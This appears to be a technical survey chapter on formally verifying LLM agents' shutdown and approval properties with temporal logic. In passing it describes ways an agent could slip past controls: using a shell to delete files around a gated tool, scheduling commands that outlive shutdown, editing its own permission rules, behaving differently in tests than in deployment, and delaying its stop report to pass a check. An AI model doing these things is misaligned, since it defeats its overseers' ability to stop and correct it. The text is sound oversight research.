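A counterexample can come from a fault in the software, the model or the formula, and the developer has to fix whichever one is wrong. For example, the run *plan, stopping, delete* may mean that the software itself finishes deletions after a stop command. The developer then has to change the software, perhaps so that it cancels unfinished deletions before it confirms the stop, and update the model to match. If the developer only edits the model to remove the step from *stopping* to *delete*, the check will pass but the software will still finish deletions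 after a stop command.

All the formulas need to be rechecked after every repair. For example, removing every step into stopping would make G(stop → G ¬delete) pass on the faulty variant but make AG EF off fail.

### Agentproof

Agentproof reads workflow graphs and runs six checks on the graph alone, such as whether every reachable node has a route to an exit. It also accepts temporal rules, which it turns into automata and combines with the graph, as in the product search above.

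The standard human-gate check tests only whether the graph contains a human node anywhere, so a workflow passes even if it has an approval step on one branch and an unguarded deletion on another. A stricter, optional check requires every path to a sensitive tool to pass through a human node. It removes all the human nodes and searches the graph from the start. If the search still reaches the sensitive tool, at least one path to that tool has no human node.

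We can apply the stricter check to the example agent by treating granted as the human node. Without granted, the agent can reach only plan, ask, stopping and off, so it passes. The faulty variant can still reach delete through stopping, so it fails. The formula ¬delete W approved gives the same verdicts and has the same weakness, since one approval covers any number of later deletions. The stricter check also doesn't distinguish between the human's answers, so a workflow in which "approve" and "reject" both lead to the deletion passes.

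Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects and ten failed the human-gate policy, which the paper gives as 27% and 55%. In one defective workflow, an email agent drafted replies to normal-priority messages and then stopped, because nobody had connected the drafting step to the sending step. The ten failures come from the weaker check, so the other eight workflows' passes show only that they contain a human node somewhere.

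The researchers wrote all 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included known bad patterns, so these percentages show that the tool can find such faults but don't measure how often real workflows have them. Whether a missing human gate is a fault also depends on the task. The researchers count one of the ten cases as a false alarm and report a precision of 0.75 for the check, which implies that three cases were clear violations and six were arguable.

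To compare searching the graphs with testing, the researchers wrote 15 temporal rules and generated ten random runs of each workflow. For two common kinds of rule, the search found every violation that the runs had revealed. It also found one that they had missed, a draft email with no human review after it.

Speed was not a problem. The graph checks took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph with 5,000 nodes, while the 18 workflows had between 5 and 12. (These timings leave out the product search, but its largest case had only 24 states.)

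### Thirty requirements and no checker run

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, wrote requirements for a more general design. A host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. They give 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a sub-task. Here are two of them, with shortened names:

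- AG(invoke(e) → validated(e)): the host agent calls an external agent or tool e only if e has passed validation.
- AG(created → AF(completed ∨ error ∨ cancelled)): every sub-task eventually ends in one of three ways.

The requirement that the host agent never skip validation is a safety property. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module works correctly, so proving this property would not show that a validated tool is harmless.

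A checker might well refute the second property. A failed sub-task can go to a retry state, start again and fail again. Unless the model counts the retries and stops at a limit, this loop is a counterexample. Some of the other properties refer to a sub-task's previous state, which ordinary CTL cannot express, so an engineer would have to add a variable that stores that state.

The paper does not report using a model checker on its two models or on running software. Its case study explains in prose how the properties would constrain an attacker. The paper leaves extracting models from code to future work. Its 30 formulas are a useful list of things to check, but it does not show that any agent satisfies them.

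### Passing checks that mislead

Mistakes are harder to notice when a check passes, because the checker usually gives the engineer nothing to inspect, whereas a failed check comes with a run that the engineer can examine.

A formula passes vacuously when it holds for a trivial reason. For example, G(stop → F off) passes vacuously if no stop command can arrive in the model. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who published an automatic test for vacuity in 1997, reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

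The simplest test is to check EF stop, which is true if the trigger can occur. When such a formula is true, PRISM returns a witness, which is a path that reaches the goal, according to the manual page *Non-probabilistic Properties*. In a tool that accepts only LTL, the engineer can check G ¬stop and expect it to fail. A more general test replaces part of the formula with something stricter. Replacing "approved" with "false" in ¬delete W approved gives G ¬delete. The example agent violates G ¬delete in the run plan, ask, granted, delete, so the original formula passed because of the approvals. If G ¬delete had passed too, the agent would never delete anything.

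A missing step is harder to detect. Suppose the software behaves like the faulty variant but the engineer has modelled the example agent. Every check is correct about the model, so the only remedy is to compare the model with the software. One way is to replay recorded runs through the model. A log in which the agent goes from stopping to delete has no matching path. The test finds only steps that occur in the logs, so the tester should provoke rare ones, for example by sending a stop command in the middle of a large deletion. (Whether the model covers everything the agent's policy can do is a larger question.)

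The engineer can also add faults to the model to test whether checking the formulas reveals them. For example, the engineer can remove the approval gate by taking out the granted state and letting ask lead directly to delete. The formula ¬delete W approved must now fail, with the run plan, ask, delete as a counterexample. If it still passes, the label "delete" may be on the wrong state or the formula may be too weak.

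The example agent has six states and 12 of the 36 possible steps between them. The model is small enough that we can add the other 24 steps one at a time and count how many break each formula.

| Formula | Added steps that break it | Which steps they are |
|---|---|---|
| ¬delete W approved | 4 | to delete, from plan, ask, stopping or off |
| the freshness formula | 5 | the same four, and delete to itself |
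| G(stop → G ¬delete) | 8 | from stopping or off to plan, ask, granted or delete |
| G(stop → F off) | 5 | from stopping to any state except off |
| G(approved → Y asked) | 5 | to granted, from any state except ask |

Together the five formulas catch 15 of the 24 faults. The first four miss the step from plan to granted, which lets the agent approve its own deletions. The nine faults that all five miss are milder. Four of them let the agent switch itself off without being asked, and adding the formula ¬off W stop would catch those four.

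None of these tests helps if the formula expresses the wrong requirement, and published specifications contain likely examples. In *Agentproof*, a rule named "Deploy approval" has the form "deploy → F approve", which requires approval after the deployment. In that tool's rule language, the approval must come before the next deployment, so a workflow that deploys once without any approval passes. The language cannot directly express "no deployment before approval", because it allows negation only in rules that forbid an event altogether. *Agentproof* reports that all 15 rules fit its language, but acknowledges that the same team wrote both the rules and the language.

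Allegrini and colleagues say in one of their properties that "It is always possible" to reach a state in which the host agent replies, but their formula, EF reply, requires only that a reply be possible from the start. An agent that can reply once and then get stuck forever satisfies EF reply but violates AG EF reply.

The test for a mistranslation is to write a few short runs by hand and decide which ones the requirement should allow before evaluating the formula on them. A run with one deployment and no approval exposes the first mistake. Exposing the second requires a small model with a dead end, because no single run can refute a formula with the path quantifier E.

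### Translating requirements with language models

Many engineers will ask a language model to write the formula. Early results were poor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that nl2spec, a 2023 system, translated 44.4% of its test sentences correctly without help and 86.11% when a user could correct parts of the translation. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that earlier tools already scored around 90% on short, regular sentences, so a high score may be due more to easy test sentences than to a better tool.

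In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. The researchers judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% correct at the first attempt, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%. Both models date from 2025.

Permissions and exclusions were among the hardest requirements. Only 17% of first attempts were correct for a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two alert conditions. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when one did. The same error could turn the file-deleting agent's rule, "the agent may delete, except after a stop command", into "if there has been no stop command, the agent may delete", which is still true if the agent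 also deletes after a stop command. Of roughly 115 wrong formulas in the study, 23 were dangerous because they could be true of a run that broke the requirement, which would let a violation pass the check.

Judging formulas by hand can also let errors through. The study counts (f ∨ ¬a) → X e as correct, but the formula has no G in front, so it constrains only the first two moments of a run. That would be wrong for a requirement meant to hold throughout.

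In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having a program test whether each answer was logically equivalent to the intended formula. They generated random formulas, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models rephrase the sentences. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.69% correctly and GPT-5.5 62.78%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Some had up to 80 symbols, far more than any rule for the example agent, so these scores probably understate performance on short requirements. But Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48.37% correctly when given instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions, where it also had to connect words to propositions.

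The English sentences were also unreliable. The researchers reviewed those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases. The models' average score then rose by about nine percentage points, so some of the apparent translation errors had come from sentences that no longer meant the same thing as their formulas.

Valid syntax is weak evidence of a correct translation. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a set of aids raised the share of well-formed formulas from Mistral-7B, a small model, from 10.0% to 92.8%, but at most 40.0% had the right meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) adds automatic tests for whether any trace can satisfy the formula and whether the formula is non-trivial, meaning that not every trace satisfies it. Both tests are worth running, but the deployment rule above would pass them.

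Language models can also write the formal model. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 turn plans written in English into a NuSMV model and an LTL formula for the goal. The model has a variable for each fact, conditions under which each action can happen, and a counter for the current stage of the plan. Excluding the 6.87% of outputs that NuSMV could not read, the checker correctly judged whether the plan was valid in 95.89% of cases. When GPT-5 judged the plans without the checker, it was right in 99.59%. Some of the generated models also passed the check without reflecting what the plan was meant to do. When the same language model writes both the formal model and the formula, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the check then passes because the two are consistent with each other.

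A person therefore has to confirm the translation, preferably without having to read LTL. Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and asks the user to approve the result. This would expose the error in the deployment rule, because "if deployed, then eventually approved" visibly reverses the order. But the system renders U as "holds until", so its English sentence would not reveal a confusion of U with W. Most people would accept its sentence for ¬delete U approved as meaning "no deletion until approval". Testing the formula on a hand-written run in which nobody approves and the agent never deletes exposes this mistake, because the requirement should allow that run and the formula rejects it.

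## How the model differs from the agent's policy

The owner of an agent wants to know what the agent will do, but a model checker examines only a model of the agent. When a language model makes the agent's choices, nobody can write its policy down as a list of states and steps. Modellers therefore usually leave the policy out and assume the language model may choose any step that the surrounding software allows. *AgentVerify* (2026) takes this approach and calls the language model a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine.

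Foster (2026) explains in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* why the policy is hard to write down. Many autonomous programs execute a policy that a developer wrote in advance. For example, a Kubernetes operator applies known corrections when a computer cluster drifts from its intended state. An agent built on a language model instead generates its course of action after it receives a goal. But it is still limited to the actions, interfaces and permissions it has, which a modeller can try to list.

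Because the model allows every choice, the checker can prove only what the surrounding software enforces. If the file-deleting agent asks for approval only because of an instruction in its prompt, the model needs a step from plan to delete, and the checker reports the run plan → delete. The example agent has no such step, so anyone who uses it to model real software is claiming that something outside the language model blocks unapproved deletions.

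Barke and Murali describe the same kind of analysis for an agent that pays refunds. The analyser checks every state the agent might be in and warns if the agent can issue a refund before it has evidence that the returned item arrived. The warning means the configuration permits a bad run, even if none has ever happened.

### Simulation

The agent and its policy also form a transition system, which we can call the policy system. It is enormous because each state has to record the whole history, since the policy may depend on any of it. Its transitions are the continuations that can occur, including anything the human might do.

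The model simulates the policy system if we can pair each state of the policy system with a state of the model so that three conditions hold:

- Every initial state of the policy system is paired with an initial state of the model.
- Paired states have the same labels.
- For every step from s to s′ in the policy system, the model has a step from the partner of s to the partner of s′.

The definition in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) is slightly more general, since it lets a state be paired with several states. For the example agent, we pair each history with the model state the agent is in when the history ends. A model that simulates the real system in this sense is an over-approximation of it.

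Suppose some run of the policy system violates G(stop → G ¬delete). The model has a path with the same labels at every step, so that path violates the formula too. If the checker has shown that no path of the model violates the formula, no such run exists. The argument works for every LTL formula, because whether a path satisfies an LTL formula depends only on the path's labels.

It also works for universal CTL, in which A is the only path quantifier and negation applies only to atomic propositions. Negating a larger formula could introduce the path quantifier E, since ¬AF p is equivalent to EG ¬p. One formula in universal CTL is AG(stop → AF off). *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) proves the result for universal CTL*, which contains both LTL and universal CTL.

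They also point out that a formula that is false in the abstract model may still be true of the original system. In that case the modeller can refine the model by splitting a state into several, as we did with stopping in the faulty variant. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) traces a large body of work to the idea of using the counterexample to choose these splits. For ordinary software, a tool can often determine whether the program could really produce the counterexample. With a language model, an engineer can try to reproduce the run, but failing to do so doesn't prove the run is impossible.

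### Formulas that claim a path exists

Suppose the faulty variant correctly describes what the surrounding software allows, and the agent's policy is to finish its work before it turns off. Other programs keep adding files for the agent to delete, so it always has more work. The agent therefore always goes from stopping to delete and never to off.

The model simulates this policy system because the agent takes only steps that the model allows. AG EF off is true of the faulty variant but false of the policy system, where no run ever reaches off.

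The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) classify AG EF reset, which has the same form as AG EF off, as universal safety combined with existential liveness. Only the universal part carries over from the model to the policy. Every situation the policy can reach corresponds to a model state from which some path leads to off, but the policy might never follow that path.

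Grouping states can also create a path that no policy could follow. Piribauer and Zschuppe give the example of a system that raises or lowers a number x by 1 at each step. If several values of x share one abstract state, the model can allow x to be 0 after exactly three steps, which a finer grouping rules out.

A modeller can still prove claims with E by recording both *may* steps, which the agent might take, and *must* steps, which are available after every history that their starting state represents. A then ranges over the may steps and E over the must steps. In the example agent, the step from stopping to off is a must step because nothing else can happen there. The steps into stopping are also must steps, provided that the human can really press stop at any time. The modeller can therefore prove AG EF off whatever the agent's policy is.

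In the faulty variant, the step from stopping to off is only a may step, and no chain of must steps connects the two states, so the checker cannot confirm AG EF off. It cannot refute the formula either, because a more obedient policy would make it true. The right answer here is "don't know", which the three-valued logics mentioned by Piribauer and Zschuppe return in such cases.

### What the human can force

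The formula AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off means that the human can always force the agent off. This is also a possibility property, but if it holds in the model, it holds under the agent's policy too, as long as the model contains all the agent's moves. The human's strategy has to work against every sequence of those moves, and a policy only selects among them.

Alur, Henzinger and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. They extend simulation to games by asking whether a group of players can force in a second system everything it can force in the first. If it can, every ATL formula about what that group can force is true in the second system whenever it is true in the first.

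A proof that the human can force a shutdown carries over to the real agent only if the model includes every move the agent has and gives the human no move she lacks. The model may add moves for the agent or omit some of the human's. If the real software ignores the stop button during a long deletion but the model lets the human stop the agent then, the proof does not carry over. The same is true if the agent can shut down the program that listens for the button and the model leaves this action out.

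The table gives the verdict for several requirements from earlier sections, assuming that the model simulates the policy system.

| Requirement | If true of the model, is it true of the policy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G(stop → G ¬delete) | yes | every run of the policy matches a path of the model |
| AG(stop → AF off) | yes | the only path quantifier is A |
| AG EF off | no | the policy may never take the path to off |
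| AG(approved → EX delete) | no | the policy may never use an approval |
| AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | yes, if the human really has the modelled moves | her strategy works against every choice by the agent |
| same alerts, same presses (HyperLTL with ∀ only) | yes | any two runs of the policy match two paths of the model |
| every run has a silent twin (HyperLTL with ∀ and ∃) | no | the policy may never produce the twin |

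The "no" result for AG(approved → EX delete) is harmless if the formula describes permission, because an agent that never uses an approval still has permission to delete.

### Actions that the model leaves out

All of this depends on the model simulating the policy system. Clarke and colleagues could guarantee this because their method builds the abstract model directly from a program's text. For an agent built on a language model, an engineer can at best do this for the surrounding code and must assume that the simulation holds for the rest of the agent. That assumption can fail in several ways.

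The most obvious problem is a tool powerful enough to do what another tool does. Suppose the software blocks the delete_file tool until a human approves, but also gives the agent a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The agent can delete a file with a shell command, overwrite it with an empty one, or write and run a script that does either. None of these actions is a call to delete_file, so a model built from tool names has no step for them.

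An honest model would let a shell command have any effect that the shell's own permissions allow. This adds a step from plan to delete, and ¬delete W approved fails. The engineer can remove the step again by running the shell under an account that cannot change the owner's files, but the proof then depends on the operating system enforcing that restriction. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the assumption that every action with an outside effect passes through the point where the software checks its rules. A shell with broad permissions breaks this assumption. (It may also let the agent schedule commands that run after it has turned off, which complicates the question of what counts as stopped.)

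The model may also be missing steps that the language model doesn't choose. In the example agent, stopping always leads to off, but a real program might hang while closing a network connection and stay in stopping forever. G(stop → F off) would then be true of the model but false of the software. If a hang is possible, the model needs a step from stopping to itself, which will make the formula correctly fail.

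### Labels that depend on judgement

Simulation also requires the labels to match. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives "authenticated", "budget exceeded" and "personal information exposed" as typical propositions. Ordinary software can determine the first two from records such as a login entry and a running total. But whether a message exposes personal information depends on what the text means, so another language model often has to judge it.

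The label "delete" can raise the same difficulty. If the agent moves a contract into a folder that the system empties every night, a program that searches for delete commands will miss the deletion. "Risky" is even harder to check because it has no fixed definition. Barke and Murali discuss the predicate "busy intersection", whose meaning differs between rush hour and 2 a.m. and between a large city and a small town. They know of no general framework for reasoning with such fallible predicates.

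If a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) supplies the label "risky", a proof of G(risky → (¬act W approved)) covers only the actions that the classifier labels risky. If the classifier misses one risky action in a hundred, an agent that attempts 1,000 risky actions will carry out about ten of them without asking for approval, even though the proof is still correct about the model.

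A more careful modeller would use two labels, "delete" for an actual deletion and "flagged" for the classifier's verdict, and allow either to hold without the other. If the software requires approval only for flagged actions, the checker returns a run in which the agent deletes a file that the classifier did not flag. This shows the engineer that the requirement depends on the classifier.

### Histories that the model merges

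In the example agent, the state `plan` stands for every history that ends in planning, whether the agent has just started or has worked for a week and read ten thousand files. A language model can behave differently in these two situations because the text it has read influences its next action.

Merging histories is safe for formulas about all paths if the merged state has every step that any of those histories allows. A modeller who works out the steps by watching the agent may miss some. Suppose the agent always asks before it deletes in short tests, so the modeller leaves out the step from plan to delete. On a longer task, the agent's earlier messages no longer fit into the language model's input, so the agent summarises them. The summary includes an approval but omits that the owner later withdrew it, and the agent deletes the file without asking again.

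If the surrounding software enforced the approval rule, it would block this deletion and the model would be right. The error comes from treating the agent's habit as a limit on what it can do. An agent may also behave differently in tests than in use, so a model built from test runs can lack steps that the agent takes only after deployment.

Some agents have no natural set of states. Barke and Murali give the example of a coding agent that starts several subagents to reorganise a program. The subagents may change files in different orders, so it is hard to find one condition that should hold throughout the reorganisation. They suggest recording the changes in an event log and writing the requirements about the log instead.

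### Changes after the check

A proof applies to the system that the engineer modelled, but agents change often. The provider may replace the language model, or a developer may edit the prompt or add a tool. The agent may also change its own later behaviour by revising its memory, plans, instructions or generated code. Barke and Murali list this self-modification as one way agents differ from the programs engineers usually analyse.

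Some of these changes are more serious for a proof than others. If the formal model lets the language model choose any allowed step, the proof doesn't rely on a particular policy, so it still holds when the provider replaces the language model or the agent writes itself a note that its owner dislikes being asked. This is a considerable advantage of leaving the policy out.

A new tool is different because it can add steps. Write access to the file that contains the permission rules is different too, because an agent with that access can turn the example agent into one that deletes straight from the plan state. Replacing the language model that judges whether actions are risky can also change the labels. An engineer can reduce these problems by recording which version of the surrounding code, tool list and rules each proof covers, and rerunning the checker when any of them changes.

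### Agents whose decision program can be checked

Some agents have a decision program short enough to check. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store their beliefs, goals and intentions in explicit data structures, and their programmers write the rules that determine how these change. For example, a rule might make an agent delete a file if it has a goal to free space and believes that a human has approved the deletion.

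Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, describe a checker for such agents called Agent Java Pathfinder. It takes the agent's own program as input and explores every possible execution of it, so nobody has to write a separate model of the program. Its formulas extend LTL with operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. If B p means "the agent believes p" and A p means "the last action to change the environment was the agent's action p", we can write

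G(A delete → B approved)

Whenever the agent's last action was a deletion, it believes a human has approved. The checker reads these labels from the agent's data structures, so it doesn't have to infer beliefs from text. The belief could still be false, for example if someone forged the approval message.

The tool assumes that each run visits only finitely many different states. It has no X operator, so it cannot express the freshness formula directly. The operator is missing partly because it is unclear what should count as the next step of a BDI program. Checking is slow because the tool executes the real program along every path. According to Dennis and colleagues, a check typically takes minutes or hours, and days in extreme cases.

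They therefore extended the tool to export the model it builds to SPIN or PRISM. The tool then has to do the slow work of building the model only once, and a faster checker can test many formulas on it. PRISM can also check requirements about probabilities. But anyone who wants to certify the agent must also justify relying on a second tool.

Even here, the checked system can differ from the one in use. Agent Java Pathfinder runs agent programs on its own interpreters, which are usually separate from the languages' standard ones. Dennis and colleagues compare this to choosing between two C compilers. The result applies directly only if the agent runs on the interpreter that the checker used.

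### Querying a language model at every state

A language model with fixed weights is also a kind of program, so we might hope to check it in the same way. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this for small tasks in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. In one, an agent has to cross a frozen lake on a grid of 16 cells without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only about a third of the time, and otherwise sideways.

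The tool starts in the first cell and prompts the language model with the agent's position to get a direction. It repeats this for every cell the agent could reach next, until there are no new cells. Since the policy has one known action in each reachable cell, the result is a Markov chain, and a probabilistic model checker can calculate the exact chance of falling into a hole. The tested language models were small, ran on a local machine, and generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

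The calculation is exact for a specific prompt, language model and program that converts the language model's answer into an action. It requires fixed random seeds, so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. If someone rewords the prompt or lets the language model sample its answers normally, the agent has a different policy and the result no longer applies.

The method also depends on the policy being memoryless, meaning that it chooses each action based only on the current state. On the frozen lake, a few queries are then enough to describe the whole policy. If the prompt also contained all earlier positions, each move could lead to as many as three new histories. After 20 moves there could be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories, each needing its own query. Most useful agents have to remember what they have read and done, so their policies are not memoryless.

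Large language models are hard to check both because they have so many possible inputs and because nobody knows how to group those inputs so that the model chooses the same action for every input in a group. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Clarke and colleagues checked a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states, which is also far too many to visit one by one. They could group its states because they knew how its operations worked. If the operations treat all members of a group alike, a formula is true of the small model made of these groups exactly when it is true of the circuit, even if the formula contains E.

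### Accuracy on recorded runs

*AgentVerify* reports experimental results that are easy to mistake for proofs. The framework has 23 LTL templates for rules about memory, tool calls, outside skills and contact with humans. One template requires approval before any high-risk tool call. The researchers wrote 15 synthetic scenarios and ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, an old model, on each with three random seeds. In one scenario, the agent deletes a temporary file and then sends an email without human approval in between.

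After each run, an analyser converted the recorded events into a sequence of labelled states and tested it against the templates. Its accuracy was 86.67%, compared with 80.00% for a simpler baseline that uses contracts to test conditions just before and after each action. The paper defines accuracy as the mean of precision and recall, but these figures are also exactly 13 and 12 out of 15, a difference of one scenario. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test.

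The analyser detected all the violations that the researchers had classed as catastrophic, while the contracts detected 83.3%. But the contracts did not flag 95.0% of the safe runs, compared with 91.7% for the analyser. *AgentVerify* also includes a monitor that applies LTL rules while the agent is running, which scored only 6.67%. The monitor missed violations spread over more steps than its time limit covered. So using temporal logic did not by itself make a method accurate.

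These scores measure how well each method's verdicts on recorded runs agreed with labels that two people assigned. Whether an LTL formula is true of a recorded run can be calculated, so the analyser's errors probably came from the templates or the conversion of events into states, which the researchers designed by hand. A score of 100% would mean that the templates and labels worked on these scenarios.

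*AgentVerify* defines its problem as checking all possible executions, with a transition for every choice the language model might make. But a model that the analyser builds from one recorded run contains only the choices made in that run. A recording in which the agent goes from plan to ask doesn't show whether the software would have let it go straight to delete. To prove the approval rule, an engineer would have to derive the transitions from the surrounding software and include every call the language model could request.

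## What counts as stopped in a deployed system

In the example agent, "off" is a single label, and nothing more can happen once it is true. Real software has no single fact like this. Suppose the agent deletes files by sending batches to a storage service, and the owner presses stop halfway through a batch. The agent's process may exit at once while the service keeps deleting the files left in its queue.

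An operator can observe several events that look like stopping. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare what they establish:

| Observation | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | it received the request, or tried to cancel | whether the work, its subtasks and messages already sent can still have effects |
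| The process exits | that one process has ended | remote tasks, credentials, timers and queue entries that outlive it |
| A server revokes a credential | the server no longer accepts that credential | credentials derived from it, cached permissions and work already accepted |
| A queue is empty | one service has nothing waiting | messages on their way from another service |

Cancelling a task often doesn't guarantee that the work has ended. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, specifies only an attempt to cancel. In *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, "stopped" is a final state of a session, but the agent's code checks for it only between actions, so a session can count as stopped while an action is still running. The designers chose this because killing a program partway through an action can leave shared data half changed.

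### A worker shared by two authorities

Zhu and Wang's main example is a remote worker that acts for two sources of authority, A and B, such as a cleanup worker that two owners have each allowed to delete files. An agent working for A has put a message on a durable queue and reserved an operation with a provider. A's owner then shuts the agent down. The controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. These observations are all correct, but the queue has already accepted the message, and the worker can still carry out the reserved operation.

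Shutting down the worker as well would stop B's jobs, even though B's owner revoked nothing, but a worker left running could use its permission from B to finish A's job.

*ResidualAuth* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which an agent schedules a data export with permission and the organisation then revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must not proceed if the agent's permission depended entirely on that grant, but it may proceed if an independent grant survives. A system that records only who can reach whom through chains of delegation cannot distinguish these two situations before the revocation. A correct model treats two histories as the same state only if every later sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. The label "approved" is too coarse because it doesn't record where the approval came from.

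### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang call a source of authority a root. Their property, root-scoped authorization quiescence, means that one retired root can no longer cause anything new. The shared worker may stay busy with B's jobs. The definition uses four terms:

- A cut is a permanent record that retires one version of an authority.
- A sink is a point where a service accepts an action, after which the action needs no further permission.
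- A fence is a rule at a sink that rejects all later actions under the retired authority.
- A carrier is anything that can keep authority alive, such as a task, a credential, a timer or a reservation.

The system is quiescent for a cut when all of these conditions hold:

- Every sink has learned of the cut and then installed its fence.
- No sink has accepted an action under the retired authority after its fence, and every such action still open at the cut, or accepted between the cut and the fence, has a receipt.
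- Every carrier that depended on the retired authority has ended, can have no further effects, has only effects with such receipts, or now relies on a different authority.
- Every message that was in transit under the retired authority has a recorded outcome.

At each sink, the central requirement has the same form as the earlier rule against deleting after a stop command:

G(fenced → G ¬accept)

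Here "accept" is true when the sink accepts an action under the retired authority. The formula starts from the fence, so a sink may still accept such an action between the cut and the fence. Zhu and Wang allow this because the cut reaches services at different times. They compare an action only with the fence at the same sink, because a single log records the order of both.

For shared work, the system records which sets of authorities would be sufficient and which set the work currently relies on. The sufficient sets are {A} and {B} if either owner's permission is enough, or only {A, B} if the work needs both. When A retires, work that relies on {A} can switch to {B} if B's permission is still current, but work that needs {A, B} has no other set to switch to. A switch happens in one indivisible step, which includes a new authorisation decision and leaves the operation unchanged.

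### From the cut to a verdict

The protocol begins when a ledger retires version e of the authority and advances it to version e + 1. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate permissions under version e. In the same step, the ledger freezes a list of the services, sinks and channels involved, and a list of the messages already sent under version e.

Each service then installs its fences and searches for carriers. Every message on the frozen list must have exactly one outcome: a known destination accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. The protocol matches messages by identifier because in a simple count, one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out. Matching also catches a message in transit between two services that both correctly report empty queues, because the message was recorded as sent but has no outcome.

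Each service signs a certificate of its local facts. A verifier combines the certificates, provided that they refer to the same cut and together cover the whole frozen list, and returns one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: the evidence establishes every condition.
- Not quiescent: the evidence shows a specific problem, such as a live task or a message without an outcome.
- Indeterminate: the evidence shows no specific problem, but some of it is missing, out of date or contradictory.

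If "quiet" means that the system is quiescent, a quiescent verdict corresponds to K quiet in epistemic logic: the operator knows that the system is quiescent. A non-quiescent verdict corresponds to K ¬quiet, meaning the operator knows that it is not. With an indeterminate verdict, the operator knows neither. A timeout never turns an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one.

A verifier must return the indeterminate verdict for a service that has no fence and no way to list its unfinished work. Such a service may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a delayed job that will delete a file tomorrow. The verifier has the same evidence in both cases, and a verdict of "quiescent" would be wrong in the second.

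### Tests and limits of the protocol

Zhu and Wang built the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker scheduled an action before the controller intervened, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action. The sink accepted the late action in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. It rejected the action in both cases with a cut and a fence, and did so again after a restart and when a process had opened the ledger before the cut. These cases show that the fence blocked the action.

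All 17 outcomes matched the expected ones. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 traces and rejected all 44 traces that the researchers had altered. They had recomputed the checksums of the altered traces, so the checker had to detect the changes from the events themselves.

The researchers set the expected outcomes, the actions were harmless records in a local ledger, and no outside service took part. The tests therefore show only that the implementation behaved as designed in these cases. The general claim that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent" rests on a mathematical proof with nine assumptions, including that the frozen list is complete and that every sink enforces its fence correctly.

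Even a correct certificate doesn't mean that every process is idle, that the agent's task is complete or that anyone has undone its earlier effects. A provider that stays unreachable can also block the certificate forever. Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate eventually arrives only under further assumptions, including that every service eventually responds and every message eventually has an outcome.

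### A stop contract in four formulas

An operator also needs to know what the pause and stop functions of an agent framework (a software library for building agents) guarantee. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out a contract with four clauses, which we can write as temporal formulas:

| Clause | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nothing gated happens while an approval is pending | G(paused → (¬act W decided)) |
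| A rejected action never happens | ∀e ¬(F rejected(e) ∧ F act(e)) |
| Each action happens at most once, even if the run resumes | ∀e G(act(e) → X G ¬act(e)) |
| Nothing happens after the caller has observed the stop | G(observed → G ¬act) |

Here act(e) is true at the moment action e takes effect and the tool can no longer take it back, such as when the tool hands off an e-mail for delivery. Sending a request to a gate doesn't make act(e) true. Without an argument, "act" covers every gated action in the run, not only the one the human is considering.

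The second formula applies before a rejection as well as after it. The simpler version, G(rejected(e) → G ¬act(e)), would allow the action to happen before the human rejected it, when the rejection would come too late to prevent it. Khan's clause is also stricter than the earlier escalation rule, which let a human refuse an action and approve it later. Under this contract, a later approval requires a new action with its own identity.

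Whether an agent satisfies the fourth formula depends on when it reports to the caller that it has stopped. If the faulty variant waits until it reaches off to report this, it satisfies the formula, because no deletion can follow off, but it still violates G(stop → G ¬delete). If it reports this as soon as it enters stopping, it violates both formulas. A program can therefore come to satisfy the fourth formula by delaying its report, without deleting any less.

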